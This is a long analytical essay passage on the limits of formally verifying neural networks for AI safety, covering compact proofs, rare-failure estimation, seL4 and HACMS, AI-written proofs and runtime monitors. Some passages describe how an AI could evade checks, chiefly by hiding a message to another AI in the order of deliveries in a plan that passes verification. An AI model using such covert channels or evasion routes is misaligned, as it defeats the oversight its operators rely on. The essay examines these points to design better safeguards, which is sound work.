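Proofs of a different property are a better test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on a network's average accuracy over all possible inputs. These bounds involve no attacker or norm ball, and the network may get some inputs wrong. They also used a different method, mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it has learned. They based their proofs on that explanation.

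Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, about 8,300 parameters and a different random starting point. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The algorithm turned out to be simple. The attention mechanism gives each of the four numbers a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 42 and 40, the 42 gets about 12 times as much weight as the 40. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

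Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one particular network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They wrote 102 versions of the program, of which these are four:

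| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. It needs no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the original sequence, so the program checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five points.

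The sub-cubic proof avoids going through every combination of three numbers. For example, it groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst about how the network handles them. It is 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, but the proved accuracy falls by another 25 points.

The cubic proof is short enough for networks this small, but its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary, and language models often have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more. Even for a one-layer network that reads four tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a cubic term of 125 trillion, compared with 2.5 billion for a quadratic term. Proofs about larger models would have to be much more compact, but the most compact proofs in these experiments gave the weakest bounds.

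The last row of the table shows one reason. Suppose a program needs the lowest possible value of

f(x, y) + g(y, z).

The quick way is to find the lowest values of f and g separately and add them, but this lets y take different values in f and g. Interval arithmetic has the same flaw when it bounds ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The mean+diff trick averages g over z and adds that average to f, so y has the same value in both. It then separately bounds the remainder of g, which is small if g hardly depends on z. This trick alone doubled the proved accuracy, and Gross and colleagues thought of it because their explanation of the network had shown which parts hardly vary.

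Gross and colleagues had less success with what they call compounding structureless errors. The network's attention weights depend on a product of four matrices. The product is almost as simple as a matrix can be, with one component about 620 times larger than the next. To avoid multiplying the matrices, a proof can replace each one with a simple approximation and bound the error. Each error is small but looks like random noise, so the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

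This is good evidence for the third premise, because two of the main causes of low certified accuracy, lost links between quantities and errors that multiply, also appear with a different property and a different method. But the evidence comes from a toy task and from networks trained in the ordinary way. In certified robustness, training networks to be provable made a large difference, and similar training might help here.

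Later work has extended the method to harder tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have obtained useful bounds for a transformer that does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3) and for networks that learn more general mathematical operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. But these networks are still small, and their tasks are exact and mathematical. The paper identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have done by hand, as the key bottleneck for larger models.

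### From proofs to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, funded the compact proofs project. ARC once described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now works mainly on estimates, which avoid the problem of compounding errors by giving up the guarantee.

Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each of size 0.01 and of unknown sign. A proof must allow for a total error of 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Someone making an estimate can assume independence unless there is evidence against it, so the estimate is usually closer to the truth. But it can be badly wrong if the errors are correlated.

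ARC also stopped requiring that people understand the explanation. In Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation of a network may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use it to estimate how often the network behaves in a given way.

Rare failures are the behaviour of most interest. If a model answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion, it fails about once a day, yet a tester who tries a million requests will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate such probabilities in transformers with one, two and four layers. They gave each model random sequences, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often it would choose a particular token next. They first ran each model about 4.3 billion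 times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities. Then they picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

One group of methods, importance sampling, changes the mix of inputs to make the rare output common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the output occurs on one in 100 million inputs. The method might find a new mix in which the output occurs one time in 100 and each input that triggers it is a million times more common than before. Counting each occurrence as one millionth gives the right answer, 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 100 million.

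The other group, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a triggering input. The best of these methods splits the network's internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, so tens of thousands of runs yield billions of artificial states. The estimated probability is the share of these states that would produce the rare output.

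Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling, like testing with attacks, depends on finding a triggering input. If the search finds none, the estimate is usually zero. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in extrapolation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the problem with transformers of the same depths. They found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate because it treats the two parts of the internal state as independent when they are not. The earlier evaluation had also adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a deployed model.

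Their own method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, eight steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in 100 million. This method was more accurate than the older extrapolation method for the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, as they might in a safety audit, the older method could do better because its estimates tend to be high, though it could still underestimate a particular risk. None of these methods gives the sound upper bound on failure that level 9 of Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale requires.

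ARC has since moved from language models to theoretical work on multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) with random weights, as the talk *Low probability estimation* describes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such a network without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, and it has yet to extend the result to trained networks. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC eventually plans to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure from its weights and then train the model to reduce that probability.

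ARC, which has a strong interest in worst-case behaviour, has moved from proofs to estimates, and then from trained transformers to untrained networks. This suggests that proofs about large trained models looked infeasible, at least for now. It is weaker evidence that they are impossible, because mathematicians often start with the simplest case, and Neyman wrote that ARC's progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first worked there in 2022.

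### Understanding larger models

Both compact proofs and ARC's estimates need some explanation of how a network works, so their progress depends partly on progress in interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He acknowledged that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have been difficult to achieve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

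Anthropic changed direction partly because of the difficulty, but Lindsey also points to an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to monitor reasoning that they don't write down. Still, a proof based on a network's mechanisms has to account for everything the network does, including the parts that nobody understands. A partial explanation may be enough to build a useful monitor but leave a proof with an error term so large that the bound is vacuous.

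Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread the evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. If he is right, explanations of large models may come sooner than most researchers expect. But Gross and colleagues understood their 8,300-parameter networks well and still couldn't stop the errors from compounding, so knowing what most neurons do would not be enough for a proof.

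### Billions of parameters

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He says even a model with a few billion parameters, which he considers very small, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He wants formal verification to be part of a varied set of safety methods, but he thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

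LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters and comes with valid certificates, but it is only an apparent counterexample because it was designed to make the proof easy. It limits the Lipschitz constant of every layer, so the proof doesn't require examining what the network has learned, and adding another billion parameters of the same kind would make the proof hardly any harder.

This refutes the claim that nobody can prove anything about a network with billions of parameters, but it supports a narrower version of what Hatfield-Dodds says. Researchers can prove a property at that scale if they know how to build it into every layer, as they do for a limit on how fast the scores change. Nobody knows of a layer design that guarantees honesty or prevents a model from helping to make weapons. LipNeXt also omits attention, which most frontier language models use. Among networks that weren't designed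 to be provable, the ones with proofs in this record covering large sets of inputs have thousands of parameters.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verifiers often treat the numbers in a network as exact, although computers round them. He thinks this makes the conclusions irrelevant. The problem does affect LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained it in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so its matrices can't be perfectly orthogonal. A fully rigorous certificate would have to subtract a small amount from the radius to allow for this. That seems manageable, and Gross and colleagues account for rounding in their proofs. But the allowance grows as rounding errors pass through more layers, and the worst case may again be much larger than the typical one.

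The fourth premise therefore holds for models like those at the frontier today. It might not hold if developers built the relevant safety properties into a competitive architecture.

### More effort and AI researchers

Another objection is that certified robustness was a small field, so we can learn little from its slow progress about what a serious effort could achieve. There is good evidence that it was small. Hu and colleagues trained their largest network on 16 processors, while frontier developers use tens of thousands. Hu's team lacked the computing power to run its scaling experiments on all of ImageNet. Its main improvement came from optimising orthogonal matrices directly, a mature technique that, as far as the team knew, nobody had used for certification. A larger field would probably have tried it earlier.

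But more effort hasn't always helped. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, new training methods for ordinary networks have barely improved on interval bound propagation since 2018. Some limits have been proved mathematically, such as the one on Gaussian smoothing for ℓ∞. More funding can't remove these limits, although a different method might avoid them.

A related objection is that AI can now do much of the research. AI systems already write computer-checked proofs of difficult mathematical results, and the bottleneck in compact proofs is that people write them by hand. The work also suits automation because a program can check each certificate and measure whether a new method improves the score. An AI system could write a separate proof for every network, using explanations too long for a person to follow.

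This is the most likely reason for the past record to be a poor guide to the future, but so far the evidence for it comes from other fields. The best ℓ∞ result at 2/255 from June 2026 is only 0.7 points above the best from 2024. AI systems doing the research would also face the same mathematical limits as people. If no short proof of a network's safety exists, even a better mathematician would have to change the network. AI is also speeding up the development of the larger models that would need the proofs.

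### How far to update

The fifth premise, that the safety proposals need proofs about the system's weights, remains open. The warning applies only to proposals that do need them.

For those proposals, Bayes' rule shows how much the record should change our minds. All the numbers here are illustrative. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(record if infeasible) / P(record if feasible),

where "infeasible" means that weight-level guarantees are infeasible at frontier scale. Suppose someone starts with even odds. They think that results as limited as these had an 80% chance of occurring if such guarantees are infeasible and a 40% chance if they are feasible. The record is then twice as likely in the first case, so even odds become two to one, and the probability of infeasibility rises from 50% to 67%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at 33%.

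The objections matter because they make a poor record more likely even if the guarantees are feasible. If a small field working on an unusually hard property had a 65% chance of producing these results anyway, the ratio would be only about 1.2, and the probability would rise from 50% to 55%. The evidence from compact proofs raises the probability instead. If it were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.5, it would change the odds from two to one (67%) to three to one (75%). But errors compound in both lines of work, so they are partly the same evidence, and the combined figure should be between 67% and 75%.

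The safety proposals may not need weight-level verification, so even 67% is too high an estimate of the probability that they fail for this reason. If there is a 50% chance that they need it, and the two questions are independent, the probability is about 33%.

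## Whether the record is irrelevant because other things are verified by other means

If a proposal can work without a proof about a network's weights, slow progress on certifying image classifiers is little evidence against it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a guarantee about either the AI system or its output, and two of the paper's seventeen authors would prefer to remove the network from the deployed system. So we need to look at what each proposal would verify and which causes of low certified accuracy would still apply.

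### Four things to verify

The proposals differ in what the verifier has to examine:

- A network's weights. The verifier proves that a trained network has some property for every input in a set. Robustness certificates belong here, and so would a proof that a language model never explains how to make a pathogen.
- A controller with a learned certificate. The verifier proves a condition on every step, such as a falling Lyapunov function, that covers both the network and the machine it steers.
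- A single output or plan. A checker examines each proposed action before anyone carries it out, and nobody proves anything about the system that proposed it.
- Software in place of a network. AI writes an ordinary program, along with a proof that the program meets its specification.

The table shows which causes of low certified accuracy recur in each case.

| Cause | Network's weights | Controller with certificate | Single output or plan | Software |
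|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness rules out useful patterns | Yes, if the property must survive attacks | Partly, if the controller must allow for disturbances | No | No |
| Exact checking can need exponentially many cases | Yes | Yes, as state dimensions increase | Only if the plan has many possible consequences | Sometimes, but a good argument can avoid them |
| Bounds lose links and include impossible values | Yes | Yes, though splitting boxes helps in few dimensions | Only when predicting consequences | Rarely, since the proof can state the links |
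| Smoothing noise must grow with dimension | Yes, for ℓ∞ | No | No | No |
| Tighter bounds make training harder | Yes | Possibly, with certified training | No | No |

The scaling record of certified robustness is directly relevant to neural network controllers, which are hard to verify for most of the same reasons as other networks. Their verifiers use the same linear relaxations as robustness verifiers, and the number of boxes needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

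Checking a single plan avoids most of the difficulty of verifying a network. If an AI system proposes a delivery schedule, the checker only has to deal with that schedule, whereas a proof about the network's weights would have to cover every schedule the network could propose. But a single plan can still have a huge set of possible consequences. A plan for running an electricity grid must be safe for every pattern of demand and every fault that the world model allows, so exponential case-splitting and loose bounds could both return. Engineers do, however, know the equations of a grid and can look for simplifications, which is much harder with a trained network.

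Conservative checks reject some safe cases here too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, describes a possible check for a DNA synthesiser. To infect someone, a virus needs a protein that gets it into human cells. The checker would therefore compare each protein that a DNA sequence codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse any sequence that might allow entry. It would also refuse some useful gene therapies, just as a robustness verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a robust image.

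Proofs about software also have to cover enormous sets of inputs. A message of 1,000 bytes can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different forms. Suppose we want to prove that a program reading a message one byte at a time never reads past the end. The program starts at position 0 and moves forward by one only while its position is below the message's length. The position can therefore never exceed the length, and this short argument covers every possible message. The number of inputs doesn't matter because we know why the program works, whereas we usually don't know why a trained network does.

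### Verified code instead of networks

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful deployed AI should generally not consist of neural networks. They expect networks to remain useful for discovering knowledge, algorithms and proofs. AI would then turn what the networks had learned into proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Processors, DNA synthesisers and other sensitive hardware would not run anything without an acceptable proof.

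Their case for this rests on the difference between learning a skill and using it. Networks are good at learning because a small change in the weights produces a small change in the error, so training can improve them step by step. A search through all possible Python programs can't be guided this way. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that once training is over, a conventional program could carry out the network's computation just as efficiently, if someone could work out what the network had learned. People sometimes manage this with their own skills. We can learn from practice how a thrown ball moves, and physicists have also written it down as an equation.

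They describe two ways to get the program. A language model could write it directly, or researchers could extract it from a network's weights using mechanistic interpretability. They see a danger in relying on a model to put all its own knowledge into code. Humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, so an AI system may need roughly human-level intelligence too, and by then it may be too late.

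### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

The proposal depends on AI finding proofs that people can trust without trusting the AI. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof by reading through it once and testing each step. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

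Finding a proof is much harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, nearly all of them nonsense. A search can skip most of these, for instance by breaking a theorem into smaller ones. A search with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations to try, but only 2,048 if the problem splits into two independent halves with ten choices each.

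An AI system can therefore search for proofs even if it is unreliable or hostile, because the checker rejects wrong proofs and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. People still have to make sure that the checker works and that the theorem states what they want.

Proofs written by AI have an advantage over most robustness certificates because they could use any valid argument, including one that no verifier's designer had thought of. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN searches only for arguments built from bounds and case splits. The record of certified robustness may therefore understate what AI provers could prove about networks.

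The time needed to check a proof grows with its length. If the shortest proof about a network has 10³⁰ cases, no computer can read it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that every statement true in all models has a proof. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated. That may be right in principle, but the proof might amount to a list of every state.

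Software usually has shorter proofs because people can design it that way. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, advise developers to write a program and its proof together, since existing code is harder to verify. Certified training follows the same principle but offers much less control, because a programmer can choose a structure that is easy to verify, while a training algorithm can only push millions of weights towards one.

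### How software proof has scaled

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges. Its developers proved that its C code always behaves as a formal specification requires. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a 2025 post on the blog microkerneldude, counts 8,500 lines of code, 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of hand-written proof. Fisher and colleagues put the proof at 480,000 lines, so the total evidently depends on what one counts.

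Both sources put the seL4 proof itself at 11 person-years. Fisher and colleagues count another two for designing and writing the kernel and nine for improving the tools. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years and that the team would need fewer than ten to do it again.

The length of the code is a poor guide to the effort of proving it correct. The microkerneldude post describes a function that sorts a list of numbers. A weak specification might require only that the result has the right length and is in order, but a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. A better specification also requires every number in the result to come from the original list and to appear the same number of times. Each new condition makes the proof longer without changing the code.

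The post cites research by Matichuk and others that found that proofs grow with the square of the size of the specification. By that rule, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need 100 times as much proof, or about 16.5 million lines, which would take 1,100 person-years at the same pace. Dividing a system into independent modules helps. Ten equal modules would each need a hundredth of the proof, so together they would need a tenth. However, that estimate leaves out the work of proving that the modules fit together, and some systems are hard to divide. In seL4, for example, almost everything depends on everything else. CompCert, a verified compiler, consists of more than ten separate passes over the program and took only three person-years.

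Quadratic growth makes verification laborious, but exponential growth is far worse. Doubling the size of a specification makes the proof about four times as long, while doubling the number of unstable ReLUs from 10 to 20 multiplies the possible cases by 1,024.

The HACMS programme tested whether software proofs stop real attackers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began by giving professional hackers six weeks to attack several vehicles. The hackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. Researchers then replaced most of its software with high-assurance code and proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials. The hackers had the full source code and another six weeks but could not break in.

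In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified camera program running on Linux, because few real systems can have all their software replaced. seL4 kept it separate from the flight software. The hackers received complete control of the Linux side and destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but this did not affect the flight-critical functions. The hackers also failed to disrupt a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two people.

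HACMS provides stronger practical evidence than anything in the robustness record. The proofs covered working vehicles, and attackers could use any remote attack. The tests excluded attacks on the hardware, and the proofs dealt with flaws in software rather than bad decisions by an AI system. Still, HACMS showed that a system can be secure even if one of its parts is unverified.

### Proofs written by AI

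The main obstacle in 2017 was a shortage of skilled labour. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were experts in formal methods. Language models have since begun to do this work. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write programs that provably meet a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for automatic verification, 44% in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of verification alone, success in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The best certified accuracy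 for ℓ∞ has risen by about one point a year. The two scales aren't comparable, but better language models have clearly helped program verification and haven't yet visibly helped certified robustness.

Work on larger systems gave mixed results in early 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, from March, showed that existing language models struggled with proofs about real software, using the example of a seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. In the paper's own method, a specially trained model suggests each step and fixed rules repair mistakes.

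In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported much better results with a simpler approach. An AI agent writes a whole proof in Coq, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the checker rejects it, the agent receives the failed step and the statement it still has to prove, then tries again, up to thirty times. The agent proved all 217 lemmas in a set taken from RustBelt, a project that verifies parts of Rust's standard library. Some of these lemmas concern types that let several threads share data safely, which are notoriously hard to reason about. The agent also proved every lemma in another collection, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

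The agent doesn't have to be honest or careful, but the checks on its work have to be thorough. Coq's Admitted command accepts a statement without proof, so the system rejects any attempt that uses it. The system also rejects any attempt that removes the lemma the agent was supposed to prove. The lemmas came from existing projects, so people had already decided what needed proving, and the model may have been trained on some of the original proofs.

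Even so, a shortage of people who can write proofs seems unlikely to hold back verified software for long, because language models can now supply much of the guidance that proof tools needed from people. The microkerneldude post, which dismissed the idea that automatic provers would soon verify anything as complex as seL4, predates this change and was discussing tools that work without human guidance. However, none of these studies used AI to verify a complete new kernel, and the models were given ready-made specifications. Writing a good specification for a new system still takes human judgement.

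Sometimes an existing program can supply the specification. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that translates old C code into Rust and proves that both versions behave the same way. The Rust version will also preserve any mistakes in the C version's behaviour, unless the specification separately excludes them.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's programme is designed to combine these approaches. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help people write a world model and specification, and would then search for proofs that a simple program could check.

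Dalrymple argued that a specification relating only a system's inputs to its outputs can define adversarial robustness, but not any physical kind of safety. His argument supports the view that robustness researchers have been proving the wrong property.

But the plan would have used many of the same methods. It included training a frontier model to become "a neural network with high verifiability", and its list of useful certificates included bound propagation and branch-and-bound alongside barrier certificates. One aim was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller that had proved safety bounds and outperformed controllers without them. Certified classifiers for CIFAR-10 have never outperformed uncertified ones. The record was therefore directly relevant to part of the original programme.

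The plan also allowed for the possibility that full proofs could not be obtained. Dalrymple revised it to accept estimates that would become correct with unlimited computation, as long as the system also searched for the worst cases. This standard corresponds to level 7 on the verifier scale, just below the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues class as strong guarantees.

ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme before choosing a team for its main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had expected to reject all the applicants. Frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway.

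Ammann's version of *Safeguarded AI*, which replaced the original thesis in May 2026, gives two reasons for the new direction. Faster AI progress led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which needs no neural network, for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

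Difficulty in verifying networks is not among the stated reasons. ARIA stopped before funding the main research, so the decision didn't follow a failed attempt at weight-level proofs. Elsewhere, though, Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and suggests learned certificates such as Lyapunov functions instead. The programme still hopes to verify neural controllers later, but its immediate work has moved towards software, where the robustness record matters least.

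### Where a network stays inside the guarantee

The claim that the record is irrelevant depends on developers being able to replace a network or check its output without relying on another network. This is least plausible for perception, language and open-ended judgement. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. Nobody has written a conventional program that recognises gibbons in photographs as well as a network does, or formally defined what makes a photograph show a gibbon.

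Turning the network into code doesn't solve this by itself. A programmer could write out every multiplication and addition in a classifier as ordinary software and easily prove that it gives exactly the same answers, but the software would be just as opaque as the network and just as vulnerable to adversarial examples. A useful translation would have to reveal the structure of what the network had learned. Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs suggests that some of a network's behaviour may have no short explanation.

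Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that uses neural networks for perception, prediction, planning and control. A checker could prove that a planned route stays at least two metres from every pedestrian. But the pedestrians' positions come from a network that interprets camera images. If the network misses someone, the proof about the route is still valid and the car may hit them. A guarantee that covers all camera images would need a proof about the perception network, over a set of inputs with at least as many dimensions as those in the robustness record.

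Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can specify safety for the whole car even if they can't specify correct object detection. "Never hit a pedestrian" is much easier to define than "recognise every pedestrian". This solves the problem of what to prove, but the proof still has to bound how often and how badly perception fails.

Extra sensors can lower that bound. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they both miss only one in a million. But in bad weather or under deliberate attack, the errors may not be independent. In the worst case, the scanner misses exactly the same pedestrians as the camera and adds no protection.

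The same problem affects a checker that contains a learned model. Suppose a DNA synthesiser relies on a network to predict whether a protein can enter human cells. An attacker could search for a dangerous sequence that the network classifies as harmless, just as attackers search for adversarial images. The guarantee would need a bound on the network's errors, including errors on sequences designed to cause them.

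### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Control engineers can often limit how much depends on the network. In the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, more cautious controller stands by as a backup. During operation, a runtime monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety after the next few steps. If not, the backup takes over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the objection that proofs will cover only short periods.

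Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Every second, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop after two more seconds at its current speed. At 100 metres from the wall, those two seconds would leave 60 metres, so the network may continue. At 79 metres, they would leave only 39, so the backup takes over one second later, at 59 metres, and stops the car 19 metres from the wall.

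The argument uses only the speed, the distance and the braking force, so it holds even if the network is huge, badly trained or malicious. Slow progress on certified robustness is irrelevant to this part of the system, because the designers only have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them.

HACMS applied a similar idea. Its researchers gave the quadcopter and the helicopter a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In the final demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside its permitted area even when a maintenance worker had loaded malicious software or a supplier had tampered with a camera.

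Dalrymple planned to use both monitors and backups. He noted that checking decisions at run time is especially useful when a proof about every possible case would take exponential computation. The backup would have stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations, but would perform the task less well. Safety therefore still reduces performance, but only while the backup is in control, whereas the loss of accuracy in a certified classifier applies to every image.

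This approach has three requirements. The monitor's reading of the machine's state must be correct, so using a network to measure the distance to the wall would reintroduce the perception problem. The machine must also have a safe state that the backup can reach in time. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft over the ocean has to keep flying. Finally, someone must be able to define which states are safe.

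For chatbots, the last requirement is the hardest. A chatbot can simply refuse to answer as a backup, but nobody can write down exactly which answers are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice causes harm may depend on countless facts about the world. Researchers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but to verify that, they would need a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs, which would again require examining its internals.

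Defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept this limit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rules out chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It also considers the approach less suitable when outcomes depend on particular people whose behaviour doesn't average out. It recommends power grids, supply chains and research management, which scientists understand well enough to model. Many narrow systems could together cover a large share of the economy.

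An AI system could also hide something harmful in a plan that passes every check, for example by encoding a message to another AI system in the order of deliveries. The same defence proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct answer. The AI system could then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. But most practical problems have many acceptable answers, and choosing among 1,024 acceptable schedules can convey ten bits. Designers could limit the number of choices, but this may exclude some of the best plans.

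### The odds when no weight-level proof is needed

The Bayesian calculation started with a 50% probability that weight-level guarantees are infeasible and raised it to 67% on the assumption that the robustness record is twice as likely if they are infeasible as if they are feasible.

For a verified firewall, the likelihood ratio should be close to 1, because certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would probably have been much the same whether or not AI can write provably secure network software. Suppose the record had a 62% chance of occurring if verified software is infeasible and a 60% chance if it is feasible. Someone who initially gave infeasibility a 50% probability would then raise it to only about 51%. The ratio might be slightly above 1 because loose bounds and exponential case-splitting can affect software proofs too.

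The results on software itself are much better evidence. Suppose, again only for illustration, that HACMS and the recent progress in AI-written proofs were twice as likely if verified software is feasible at the scale of critical infrastructure as if it is not. Someone who had put the probability of infeasibility at 50% would then lower it to 33%.

The earlier estimate that the proposals have a 33% chance of failing because of weight-level verification assumed a 50% chance that they need it. That chance varies greatly with the use:

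| Use | Chance that it needs weight-level proof | Chance of failing for that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verified firewall | 2% | 1% |
| Power grid with a monitor and backup | 20% | 13% |
| Car that relies on cameras | 60% | 40% |
| General-purpose chatbot | 95% | 64% |

The last column multiplies each chance by 67%. It leaves out every other way to fail, such as a bad specification, which for a chatbot may be the larger problem. The 67% is for frontier-scale networks, so it is probably too high for the smaller networks a grid or a car would use.

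## When a valid certificate does not cover the danger

A proposal that avoids proofs about weights can still fail if its proof leaves out the danger. Researchers have found three ways a correct robustness proof can give no protection. The proof may establish a property that nobody wants, assume a limit that attackers ignore, or describe a different network from the one the computer runs. Proofs about controllers, plans or software could fail in similar ways.

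### Proving the wrong property

A classifier should give the same answer throughout a norm ball only if the correct answer also stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used MNIST's handwritten digits to look for cases where the correct answer changes within the ball.

The researchers wrote a program that took a test image, found the most similar image of a different digit (allowing small rotations and shifts), and used it to alter the original as far as the radius allowed. One of them also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

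At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, each pixel can change by 40% of the range from black to white. The program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had certified at this radius for 87% of the MNIST test images. On the program's images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's on only 63%. On the handmade images, its label matched theirs on 12%. The proof was correct, but if someone can turn a three into a five within the radius, a certificate for the three guarantees that the network will get the five wrong.

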